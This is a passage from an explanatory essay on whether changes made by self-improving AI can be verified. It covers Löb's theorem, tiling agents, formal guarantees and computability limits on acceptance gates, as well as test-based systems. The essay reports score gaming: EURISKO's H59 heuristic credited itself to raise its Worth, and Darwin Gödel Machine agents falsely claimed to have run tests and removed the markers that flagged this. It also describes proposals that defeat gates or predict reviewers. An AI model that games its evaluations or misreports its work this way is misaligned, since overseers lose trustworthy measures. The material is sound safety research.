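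The target theorem is harder to deal with because it concerns everything the machine will do for the rest of its life, in an environment that the axioms have to describe correctly and in enough detail. Schmidhuber answers worries about difficult proofs by saying that people face the same limits. That's true of people who insist on proof, but engineers routinely adopt improvements whose benefit they can't prove, which a Gödel machine has to ignore.

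### Löb's theorem

An agent that acts only on proofs also has trouble approving a successor that works the same way. Suppose the agent acts only after proving, in a formal system *T*, that its action will achieve its goal. It considers building a faster successor that also uses *T*. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because a successor is useful partly for finding actions the agent can't foresee. So it needs a general argument that the successor will do only what *T* proves to be good, that whatever *T* proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be good.

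The second step is the problem. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *A*, then *A*", then *T* already proves *A*. His theorem covers any system that can express ordinary arithmetic and follows three rules about its own proofs:

- If *T* proves a statement, it also proves that it proves it.
- *T* proves that if it proves both "if *X*, then *Y*" and *X*, it also proves *Y*.
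- *T* proves that if it proves *X*, it proves that it proves *X*.

Write □*A* for "*T* proves *A*". Gödel showed how to construct sentences that refer to themselves, so there is a sentence *L* that amounts to "if *T* proves *L*, then *A*". Suppose *T* proves □*A* → *A*. It can then reason as follows:

1. □*L* → □(□*L* → *A*), because □*L* → *A* is what *L* states.
2. □*L* → □□*L*, by the third rule.
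3. □*L* → □*A*, from lines 1 and 2 by the second rule.
4. □*L* → *A*, from line 3 and the assumption that □*A* → *A*.
5. *L*, because line 4 is what *L* states.
6. □*L*, from line 5 by the first rule.
7. *A*, from lines 4 and 6.

These steps work for any statement *A*. If *A* is "1 = 2", then a system that proves "if this system proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" also proves that 1 = 2. A consistent system therefore can't prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it. Adding this principle as an axiom gives a stronger system that can prove the old system's theorems are true, but still can't prove the same about its own theorems.

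Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. They say an agent "tiles" if it would approve a successor of its own kind, which would approve another, the way identical tiles cover a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trust between such agents as a proof that whatever the later ones conclude will be true.

An agent can still use a proof it has in hand without violating the theorem. If the successor presents a proof that a particular action is safe, the agent can check each line and reach the conclusion itself. It needs the forbidden statement only when it has to approve in advance every proof the successor might find.

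When a Gödel machine's rewrite includes a new proof searcher, the machine has to judge the later rewrites that searcher will accept. Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the target theorem covers all later rewrites too, because the utility includes their effects. Such a proof would cover them, but the obvious way to prove the theorem is to argue that the new searcher will accept only good rewrites because it will have proved them good, and Löb's theorem blocks that argument. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds that the machine can't affirm even the reasoning it used before the change. The target theorem compares the future with the rewrite to the future without it, and the machine can't use this argument to show that its later rewrites will be good in either one.

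### Weaker successors and a countdown

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent using *T*₁₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₈. After ten changes the agent uses *T*₀ and can't approve anything further by this method. Starting higher allows more changes, but a billion changes would need a billion levels, and each version would be able to prove less than the one before.

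Milawa, a theorem prover, replaces its proof checker when someone proves that the new one accepts only statements the old one could also have proved. This avoids the descent because it doesn't require a proof that either checker is right. Anyone who trusts the first checker can trust all the later ones. Later versions may find proofs much faster, but they can't prove anything the first couldn't.

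Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky introduced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Benja Fallenstein devised one of the paper's constructions, which uses the same system for every successor. The system has a symbol κ for a whole number whose value the axioms don't specify. Under its restricted rule of trust, if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, the statement holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

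Suppose each agent must prove, before it acts, that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. If a successor has proved this, the first agent can conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. The first agent's own step brings the total to κ, which is what it had to prove. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on.

Löb's argument fails here because the rule never gives back exactly the statement that went in. For a statement that doesn't mention κ, such as 1 = 2, the rule gives only "if κ is greater than 0, the system doesn't prove that 1 = 2". A consistent system of this kind can't prove that κ is greater than 0, so the agent can't prove that its guarantee covers even one step. With stronger assumptions than the agent's, people can see that the axioms hold whatever number κ stands for, and therefore that the guarantee covers any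 number of steps. The method also works better for goals that an agent can meet one step at a time, such as never deleting a file, than for the goal of eventually finishing a task.

In Yudkowsky's summary, the paper's constructions show that agents can avoid the obstacle, but they only partly resolve the underlying puzzles. The constructions extend to partly unknown deterministic environments, though only very crudely to probabilistic ones. The paper also has no good rule for agents with limited computing power. Yudkowsky thinks that requiring the best possible action is impossible for such agents and that accepting any good enough action is too weak. He also calls Schmidhuber's rule for switching underspecified.

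In the discussion below the post, a critic argued that so many unrelated AI designs were possible that work on any one of them had a tiny chance of being relevant. He asked why the paper's model of a self-improving AI was more likely to be useful than one based on the Chinese economy or on a chess program that tunes itself. He expected that spreading rationality and concern for global welfare would be a more cost-effective way to reduce the risk from AI. Yudkowsky compared the work to describing how a computer with unlimited power would play perfect chess. He said that the description wouldn't produce a practical chess program, but that someone who couldn't give it hadn't understood the game.

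Today's AI systems are trained networks that act without requiring a proof first, so the critic was right to doubt that people would build this design. His argument is weaker against the theorem itself, which limits any gate that demands proofs from a fixed system once that gate has to approve its own replacement.

### Changing what the successor may do, or how the agent believes

Another approach limits what the successor can do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* distinguishes approving one judgement that another agent has made from approving every judgement it might make. It gives a logic for approving single judgements, using a notion of what an agent may assert that is weaker than truth. If the second agent may think but not act, the first only has to consider the second's judgements one at a time. For a self-modifying machine, this could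 mean leaving the code that acts unchanged and letting the machine rewrite the rest, but the code that acts would then never improve.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the logics used to describe knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy. The usual ones include the three rules that Löb's argument needs. They also assume either that whatever an agent knows is true or that an agent never believes a contradiction. Either assumption makes these logics inconsistent if the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs like *L*. The paper presents two replacements as defensible models of human-like knowledge and belief. Any replacement that keeps self-referential sentences and ordinary reasoning has to weaken one of the three rules or the agent's confidence in itself. For example, an agent might sometimes believe something without believing that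 it believes it.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use probability. Löb's argument needs the agent to be certain that a statement is true if it is provable. An agent that is only 99.9% sure can't turn that confidence into line 4 of the proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that Stuart Armstrong pointed this out in 2013 but didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it received its evidence.

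To use this approach, an agent needs sensible probabilities for mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or disproved. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, treats these probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. If a ticket pays a dollar when a certain very distant digit of π is 7, a reasonable price before anyone has calculated the digit is about 10 cents. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The prices therefore can't keep showing a pattern of mistakes that such a trader could detect, because the trader could exploit it forever.

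The algorithm therefore comes to trust its own future probabilities. Its current probability for a claim, conditional on later giving that claim a probability of at least 80%, is roughly 80% or more. This doesn't require a proof that its later beliefs will be correct, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

This trust has two drawbacks. First, the guarantee holds only in the limit, so the algorithm may make any finite number of mistakes before then, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Second, the agent loses the protection that proofs were meant to give, which was to stop risk from building up over many changes. Its remaining doubt will build up unless it is a single doubt about assumptions that all the approvals share, and the agent would have to know which kind of doubt it had.

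### An untrusted suggester

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also describes a design that separates creative search from the decision to act. The successor has two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester may use any method to propose an action and a proof that the action meets the goal. If the verifier finds the proof valid, the successor takes the action. Otherwise it takes a default action, such as doing nothing, that its builder has already shown to be acceptable.

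The builder has to examine only the verifier and the default. The suggester can be a neural network that nobody understands, and if it produces nonsense, the successor does nothing. The suggester could even be hostile, but it could then pick the worst action that passes the verifier, so the design is only as safe as the statement that must be proved.

The separation depends on a theorem remaining a theorem whatever else the agent learns, so that it doesn't matter what the suggester left out, whereas an expected value can change with every new fact. Suppose a suggester proposes selling some equipment and proves that, given the price on offer, the sale is worth more than doing nothing. The verifier could accept this proof even though the suggester also knew that the buyer was bankrupt. The discussion of the tiling paper gives this as a reason why the separation won't work for agents that maximise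 expected utility.

Even in pure logic, the builder has to infer "this action is safe" from "the verifier accepted a proof that this action is safe", which raises the problem of Löb's theorem again. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) automates a step of this form in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). It uses two copies of the logic, an outer one in which the user works and an inner one described within the outer logic as a mathematical object. For almost any statement, the program produces a theorem in the outer logic that if the statement is provable in the inner logic, then it is true.

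Fallenstein and Kumar get round Löb's theorem by adding to the outer logic the assumption that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This is an uncountable infinity too large to reach by forming all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists often study this assumption, but they can't prove it from their usual axioms if those are consistent. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) notes, Kumar had already shown that a model of set theory inside HOL gives a model of HOL inside HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar derived the model of set theory from the simpler assumption that the cardinal exists.

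One example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If every update must leave the replacement mechanism unchanged, one theorem about the proof checker is enough. Allowing updates that change the mechanism is harder, because each new version has to reason about the next. The outer logic always needs one more inaccessible cardinal than the inner one, so a fixed number of cardinals would allow only a fixed number of updates.

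Fallenstein and Kumar solve this with a countdown like the one with κ. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and all the later versions it permits, behave safely for *t* updates. Before installing *v*, the system requires a proof that for every *t*, if there are *t* inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(*t*, *v*). They prove that if this is provable in the inner logic, then *t* + 1 inaccessible cardinals are enough to establish Safe(*t*, *v*) in the outer logic. The present version has to be safe for *t* + 1 updates. Installing *v* is the first of these and leaves *t*, so the present version needs *t* + 1 cardinals for *t* + 1 updates. Because the two numbers still match, the next version can use the same argument.

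Someone still has to assume that there are enough cardinals for every *t*. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal is a single, stronger assumption that more than guarantees this. People who accept that assumption can approve the system once, however many updates follow.

The automation took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proofs. It showed that a computer can produce and check this kind of reasoning in full. Fallenstein and Kumar left applying it to a working self-modifying system for later. Their operating system is only an illustration, and its goal of leaving one file alone is much easier to state than most goals people would give an AI.

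### Proofs about the outside world

Most of the harm that people fear from AI would happen outside the computer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general form for guarantees about the outside world. Such a guarantee has three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The result can be a proof that the AI never breaks the specification or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does.

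Suppose a robot arm takes half a second to stop, and the specification forbids it from touching anyone while it is moving. In the world model, people move no faster than three metres a second and the arm's sensors detect everyone nearby. A person can then cover at most 1.5 metres before the arm stops. If the arm begins to stop whenever someone comes within two metres of the area it can reach, a short proof shows that it meets the specification.

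A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its world model. Someone on an electric scooter travelling at six metres a second would cover three metres in that half-second and could be hit, even though every step of the proof is valid. Hibbard made much the same objection to proof-based agents.

The proposal answers part of the objection. Its world model doesn't have to be complete, and the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the AI. The robot's model gives only a maximum speed for people, without predicting where they will walk, and the designers can deliberately set this speed too high. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends such caution where it is feasible. With a limit of ten metres a second, the arm would have to begin stopping when someone was still five metres away. The scooter rider would be safe, but the arm would stand still more of the time.

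The proposal also lets a guarantee rest on a set of world models, or on a probability distribution over them, instead of a single model. This helps when the designers don't know which of several models is right, but not when all of them leave out the same thing. If a verifier proves that the chance of harm is below one in a million according to the models, but there is a 1% chance that the models all leave out something important, the designers can't claim an overall risk much below 1%.

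This reply to the objection is fairly convincing for a robot arm, a chemical plant or a power grid, because engineers can often find cautious limits that still leave the machine useful. It is much weaker for an AI that talks to people. If the model allows that readers might do anything, no message can be proved safe. A narrower model would have to rule out some responses to a message for every reader, and nobody knows how to establish that no reader would ever respond in those ways.

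The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple to develop tools for guarantees of this kind. In 2025 and 2026 AI systems also became much better at writing formal proofs, which makes the verifier's work easier but doesn't make a world model more accurate. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper didn't match its Lean code even though every term in pure mathematics has an exact definition, and the designers of a world model also have to formalise people and machinery, which are harder to define.

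Self-improvement adds to this work because a change to the AI can make its old world model incomplete. If a revised robot controller learned to throw objects, the proof about stopping distances would still be valid, but standing two metres away would no longer be enough to keep a person safe. A gate that required only a new proof based on the old model would accept the revision. A safe gate would also have to check whether the model still covered everything the new version could do, and that check requires information from outside the old model.

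## What no automatic gate can guarantee

A gate that requires proofs leaves most of the work to whoever proposes the change. A gate that could check any proposed version without being given a proof, and then accept or reject it, would be more convenient. Computability theory, the study of which questions programs can answer, limits what such a gate can do, no matter how fast it runs or how well its builders understand the outside world.

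### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs do, such as always adding two numbers correctly. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

No automatic tool can recognise every program that adds correctly and reject every one that doesn't. *Design, Implement and Verify*, a discussion on LessWrong, shows this with an example. A program receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and runs another program, *T*, for *a* steps. If *T* has finished by then, the first program returns *a* + *b* − 1. Otherwise it returns *a* + *b*. It adds correctly for all inputs if and only if *T* never finishes. A tool that could check any adding program could therefore determine whether any given program runs forever, which would solve the unsolvable halting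 problem.

The theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not its text, so a tool can easily check whether a program has more than a hundred lines. It also doesn't rule out a tool that sometimes answers "don't know", or a proof that one particular program adds correctly.

### A program that defeats its gate

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and colleagues ask what this kind of limit means for self-improvement. In their model, the current system *p* and the proposed replacement *q* are both programs. The gate is a third program that reads the code of both and always finishes by accepting or rejecting *q*. Every program has a true score, which may be impossible to compute. In the simplest version, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. *q* is an improvement if it scores higher than *p*.

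No gate in this model can be both sound and complete. To see why, let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. For any gate, someone can write a program *q* that does the following:

1. Run the gate on *p* and *q*.
2. If the gate accepts *q*, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects *q*, output 1.

If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no better than *p*, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way, and *q* always finishes because the gate does.

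Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is classical and that, for a fixed *p*, Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect gate. Their proof adds a specific program that the gate misjudges because the program uses the gate's own decision. Real systems that exploit their tests do something similar but less extreme. The three main theorems have Lean proofs, so the main question is how well the model fits real systems.

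Rejecting this *q* would be a very small loss, because a program that prints 1 has the same score and the gate could accept that instead. The loss matters more if nobody proposes the simpler program.

### Searching, randomness and secrecy

Moser and colleagues prove that no search that always finishes can find an improvement in every list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. This limit applies even to a gate that only has to return one improvement, rather than judge every candidate correctly.

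To make the search fail, the source puts a program *q* at the top of the list and copies of *p* everywhere else. This time *q* runs the search, then outputs 0 if the search picked *q* and 1 if it didn't. If the search picks *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no better than *p*. If it picks a copy of *p*, that isn't an improvement either. If it picks nothing, *q* outputs 1, so the search has missed an improvement.

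Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help. Suppose a randomised gate has at least a two-thirds chance of deciding correctly for each pair of programs. An ordinary program could go through every possible sequence of coin tosses (1,024 sequences for ten tosses), work out how likely the gate is to accept, and accept if the probability is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate that uses no randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

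Unpredictable tests make cheating harder, but some program defeats the gate even if the proposer can't see the coin tosses or the gate's code. A proposer can also learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. Secrecy therefore protects against some proposers but doesn't make the gate correct for every program. Letting the gate change its rules over time doesn't help, because for each state it can reach, some program defeats it. Adding a separate AI reviewer doesn't help either, because one program can simulate the whole group.

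### Improvements that a proof-demanding gate misses

A gate that accepts only changes with valid proofs, as a Gödel machine does, can be sound, but according to Moser and colleagues it will miss infinitely many real improvements.

In their example, proving that *q* is better than *p* includes proving that *p* never outputs 1. If *p* runs forever, it never outputs 1, but there may be no proof of that. If every program that runs forever had such a proof, anyone could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching for the proof, until the program finished or the proof appeared. So for any sound proof system, some program runs forever although the system can't prove it. Replacing that program with any of the infinitely many programs that output 1 would be an improvement, but the gate has to reject all of these replacements.

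The loss may be smaller than "infinitely many" suggests. If someone has proved that *p* fails, then every *q* that outputs 1 is easy to verify, because the record of its run proves that it does. In this example, the gate misses improvements only when nobody can prove that the current version fails. With a more demanding goal, such as never giving a wrong answer, it may also be impossible to prove that the new version succeeds. The theorem doesn't establish how many of the missed improvements anyone would have wanted.

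### Time limits, and what they miss

The gate can provide these guarantees if it considers a fixed number of proposals and scores each program only on what it does within a fixed time. Suppose the gate considers 100 proposals, the source has a minute to produce each one, and each program gets a minute to run. In at most 201 minutes, the gate can run *p*, generate and run every proposal, and return the first one that scores higher than *p*. The earlier trick fails because *q* would have to run the gate to compute its decision, and that takes longer than the minute *q* has.

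The same method works for an agent acting in an environment if the number of possible actions and observations is limited, the environment's probabilities are known exactly, and the agent has a time limit at each step. But it may be far too slow to use. With ten possible observations at each of twenty steps, the gate might have to consider 10²⁰ histories.

These guarantees cover only the score the gate measures. Moser and colleagues show that a series of updates can raise this score every time while the true score falls. Suppose there are six tasks, the true score counts every task the program eventually solves, and the gate counts only those it solves within a minute. The original program solves all six but takes just over a minute on each. Each update makes the program fast on one task but causes it to fail another.

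| Version | Solved within a minute | Solved later | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate is sound and complete for the measured score, and it accepts all three updates. No deception is involved. The updates are improvements for an owner who needs answers within a minute. The problem arises when the time limit is there only to shorten testing.

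Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing the system with a longer time limit. A two-minute test would show that the original solved six tasks and the latest version solves three. It would still not detect the loss of answers that took longer than two minutes, and nobody knows how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

These worst-case theorems rule out a gate that is right about every program and every source of proposals, but they don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for limited kinds of change. They also don't cover a gate that consults a human, because a human isn't a program that *q* can run. A human may still judge badly, however, and a system might learn to predict a reviewer's decisions well enough to produce proposals that she would wrongly accept.

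### Classifying changes as safe or dangerous

Another limit comes from statistics. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a March 2026 preprint by Arsenios Scrivens, considers gates that classify each proposed change as safe or dangerous based on some of its features. At step *n*, the gate has a chance δₙ of accepting a dangerous change and a chance TPRₙ (the "true positive rate") of accepting a safe one. For a gate to count as safe, Scrivens requires the sum of the δₙ over all steps to be finite and the sum of the TPRₙ to be infinite.

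He assumes that the two kinds of change overlap, so that any range of feature values that contains safe changes also contains dangerous ones. Under this assumption,

TPRₙ ≤ *C* × δₙ^β,

where *C* and β are constants that depend on the overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. If the gate becomes stricter about dangerous changes, it must eventually reject most safe ones too.

If the risk δₙ falls as 1/*n*² and β is 3/4, then TPRₙ is at most *C*/*n*^1.5. The sum of 1/*n*^1.5 over all steps is about 2.6, so the TPRₙ values add up to at most about 2.6*C*, however long the system runs. Scrivens proves a similar result for every power-law schedule, in which the risk falls at least as fast as 1/*n*ᵖ for some *p* above 1, provided the overlap is large enough. The result doesn't cover some schedules whose risk falls more slowly but still has a finite sum, so a classifier might meet both conditions under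 those.

He also calculates a limit for a fixed number of steps. Suppose the system makes a million proposals and the total allowance for risk is 1, which leaves one in a million for each step. The gate gives every change a score, and the scores of safe and dangerous changes follow bell curves of the same width, with safe changes scoring one standard deviation higher on average. To accept only one dangerous change in a million, the gate has to set its threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the dangerous average, which is 3.75 above the safe average. If every proposal were safe, the gate would then accept only about 87 of the million, compared with about 500,000 for Scrivens's alternative, which he calls a verifier.

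The figure of 500,000 assumes that the verifier accepts half of the safe changes, and the figure of 87 depends on how well the classifier's score separates safe changes from unsafe ones. If safe changes scored five standard deviations higher than unsafe ones, the classifier would accept about 597,000 by the same formula, more than the verifier does. The separation was below 0.1 in three systems that Scrivens measured, and at that level the classifier would accept fewer than two safe changes. Classifiers therefore do badly in this comparison when their features are only weakly related to safety, but a better feature could change the result.

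### Does the verifier assume the hard part?

Scrivens's verifier starts from a system already shown to be safe. Suppose a robot's controller keeps it at least 30 centimetres from every obstacle in a list of scenarios, and changing the controller's parameters by one unit never moves the robot's path by more than ten metres. A change of less than 0.03 units then moves the path by less than 30 centimetres, so it can't cause a collision in those scenarios. The verifier accepts any version less than 0.03 units from the original and rejects all others. It never accepts a dangerous version, and checking the distance takes very little computation.

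This gate also sorts changes into those it accepts and those it rejects. The theorem doesn't apply to it because its feature, distance from the original, doesn't meet the overlap assumption, since all changes within 0.03 units are safe. A classifier that used the same distance would do just as well, so the advantage comes from knowing in advance a region that contains only safe changes.

Scrivens argues that safe and dangerous changes unavoidably overlap for classifiers, partly because no gate would be needed if they were perfectly separable. But his verifier needs only one region without dangerous changes. Finding that region is most of the work, because someone has to verify the original system, measure its safety margin and establish how much a change in the parameters can affect its behaviour.

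For systems with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculated a limit on that effect. For GPT-2, an early language model, he estimated the limit from 100 random changes and multiplied it by five to be cautious. He counted a changed version of GPT-2 as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes he tested inside the region passed. By the rule of three, that result shows only that the failure rate is below about 6%, and random changes may miss a direction in which the model is unusually sensitive. He acknowledges that the guarantee for GPT-2 depends on the estimate being high enough.

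The region also limits how far the system can change. A gate could accept 500,000 versions that are all slight variations on the original, and Scrivens counts safe changes whether or not they improve anything. Using an accepted version as the new centre doesn't extend the region by itself. If that version is 0.02 units from the original, the known limit guarantees safety for only another 0.01 units around it. To go further, someone has to measure the new version's margin, which is the laborious check the gate was meant to avoid. For a network with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, the calculated region fits only about two training steps.

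Using the verifier therefore requires assuming that much of the hard part is already solved. The verifier can save work between full checks, but a system that kept improving would still need those checks.

### Choosing programs that can be verified

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, had already argued more broadly that AI can't be verified. Every checker may contain mistakes, so it needs another checker, which needs another, and so on. The chain usually ends with a person, whose reasoning nobody can verify with current technology. More checking can raise our confidence but never make it complete. Since an AI can be a checker too, he concludes that AI is unverifiable and therefore potentially unsafe.

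This argument rules out complete certainty, but it applies equally to checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051. It doesn't show that the remaining doubt is large. Yampolskiy himself says we can get as much assurance as we are willing to put resources into. The practical questions are how much of the trusted base a self-change would alter and how much work it would take to recheck that part.

Yampolskiy (2015) discussed Rice's theorem in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. He wrote that an AI searching through all possible programs couldn't reliably test whether each one was intelligent, but he accepted that programs designed for a particular purpose avoid this problem. Designing programs this way still leaves the problem of deciding what counts as an improvement, for example when one version is better at chess and another at poker.

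The usual reply to arguments from Rice's theorem is that engineers don't have to judge every possible program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge makes this reply to a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Alfonseca and colleagues imagined a program that runs another program and then does something unsafe. The first program is safe only if the second never finishes, so a perfect safety test would solve the halting problem. CSER answers that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers can write programs in a form they can verify, and they could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

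*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes using only programs that are certain to finish. A checker can then run such a program on any input and wait for the result, though it can check every input only if there are finitely many. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that checking one finite system doesn't guarantee that whatever it turns into will be safe. He adds that a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI too, and would need its own supervisor.

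Checking each new version before it runs addresses the first objection, because the gate then doesn't need one guarantee that covers every future version. Each check may still take too long. The second objection is weaker when the proposer has to supply a proof. Lean's kernel can check proofs from far more capable AI systems.

The reply from engineering works best when the gate can require changes to be written in an easily verified form. AI systems can already write some programs of this kind. The talk *Provably Safe AI* reported tests in which people wrote only the specification and AI systems did the rest. The success rate was 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. The gate can reject the failures, and the AI system can try again.

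Much of what a language model does depends on its weights, and training adjusts them to improve a score, whether or not anyone can verify the result. If a self-improving AI could change its weights only in ways that people know how to verify, it might have to give up many of the changes that improve today's systems.

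## Self-changes accepted because they pass tests

When nobody can prove that a change is an improvement, developers usually test it. A test doesn't require anyone to understand why a change works, so developers can test changes to code, instructions and weights. But a search for high scores can find changes that raise the score without improving anything. This happened in one of the first self-improving programs, in the early 1980s.

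### The heuristic with a score of 999

EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford, searched for new ideas in areas such as number theory, chip design and the war game Traveller. It stored each idea as a record with labelled slots. One slot, Worth, held a score of up to 1,000. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the Worth of Traveller's energy gun started at 500 and eventually fell to 100. Another slot named the idea's creator, which was always Lenat at first but increasingly one of the program's own heuristics.

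The heuristics were records too, so EURISKO could score and edit them. Lenat's *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983) describes one such edit. EURISKO copied a successful heuristic and changed an "and" in its conditions to "or". The copy seemed relevant far more often than the original but proved relevant no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It followed each rule only some of the time, recorded how well the rules did, and kept two permanently.

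This is a reasonable way to accept changes as long as the scores reflect the changes' real value. But one of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard. Lenat put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it. A gate that relies on scores needs the same protection for the part of its trusted base that calculates them.

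EURISKO had less success with its ordinary code. Lisp has a fast test for whether two things are the same object and a slower one for whether they have the same contents. EURISKO replaced the slow test with the fast one in parts of its own program, which occasionally helped, but most of the replacements were bugs. Its attempts to change the code that controlled its work always produced bugs. Lenat concluded that a random change to a large program will probably break it. EURISKO did better with code stored in small labelled slots, because each label indicated what the code was for and roughly how long it should take to run.

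Outsiders couldn't check any of this for decades, because Lenat didn't release the program. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) says there was no known confirmation of the program's results. The code has since turned up in Stanford's archives, and *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that someone has run it.

### Benchmarks in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs that a Gödel machine requires with scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proved beneficial. For example, a new tool for running tests might help one coding agent and confuse another.

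Their system starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The language model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the program around it, including its tools and instructions. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
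2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it looks promising.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The score therefore affects how often an agent has offspring more than whether it survives. Keeping weak agents lets the system return to an idea that improves results only after several further changes. It also limits the harm from a bad change, because the changed agent doesn't replace the good version it came from.

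After 80 rounds, the system's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system did worse without the archive or when the original agent made all the changes. Some of the gain may be luck, because the highest of many scores tends to overstate an agent's ability. But if 80 equally good agents each attempted 200 tasks and solved about half, luck would raise the top score by only about nine points, far less than the 30-point gain on SWE-bench Verified.

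Zhang and colleagues assume an agent that does better on the benchmark is also better at improving itself. The comparison with the unchanging original agent supports this, but an agent could be good at repairing other people's code but poor at redesigning its own. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

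The system also found ways to satisfy its measures without doing the task. Some agents claimed to have run tests that they hadn't run. The Decoder reports that the system developed markers to flag such claims but removed them in some cases. As with H59, the system could alter something that its evaluation relied on. The researchers ran the agents in isolation and recorded every change, so people could trace what had happened.

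Zhang and colleagues didn't let the agents change the archive or the rule for picking parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the earlier Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. For these systems, a checker has to examine changes to that procedure as well as the agents it produces.

### One error budget for every change

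Suppose an AI tries 1,000 useless changes and tests each one at the 5% level, so each has a 5% chance of passing. About 50 will pass. If the AI also tries ten real improvements and the test accepts eight of them, then 50 of the 58 accepted changes, or 86%, are useless.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets a single limit on the chance that the system ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and divides that limit among all the tests. If the limit is 5%, one of its schedules allows test number *k* an error chance of 5%/(*k*(*k* + 1)).

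| Test | Chance of wrongly accepting a change |
|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% |
| 2nd | 0.83% |
| 3rd | 0.42% |
| 10th | 0.045% |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% |

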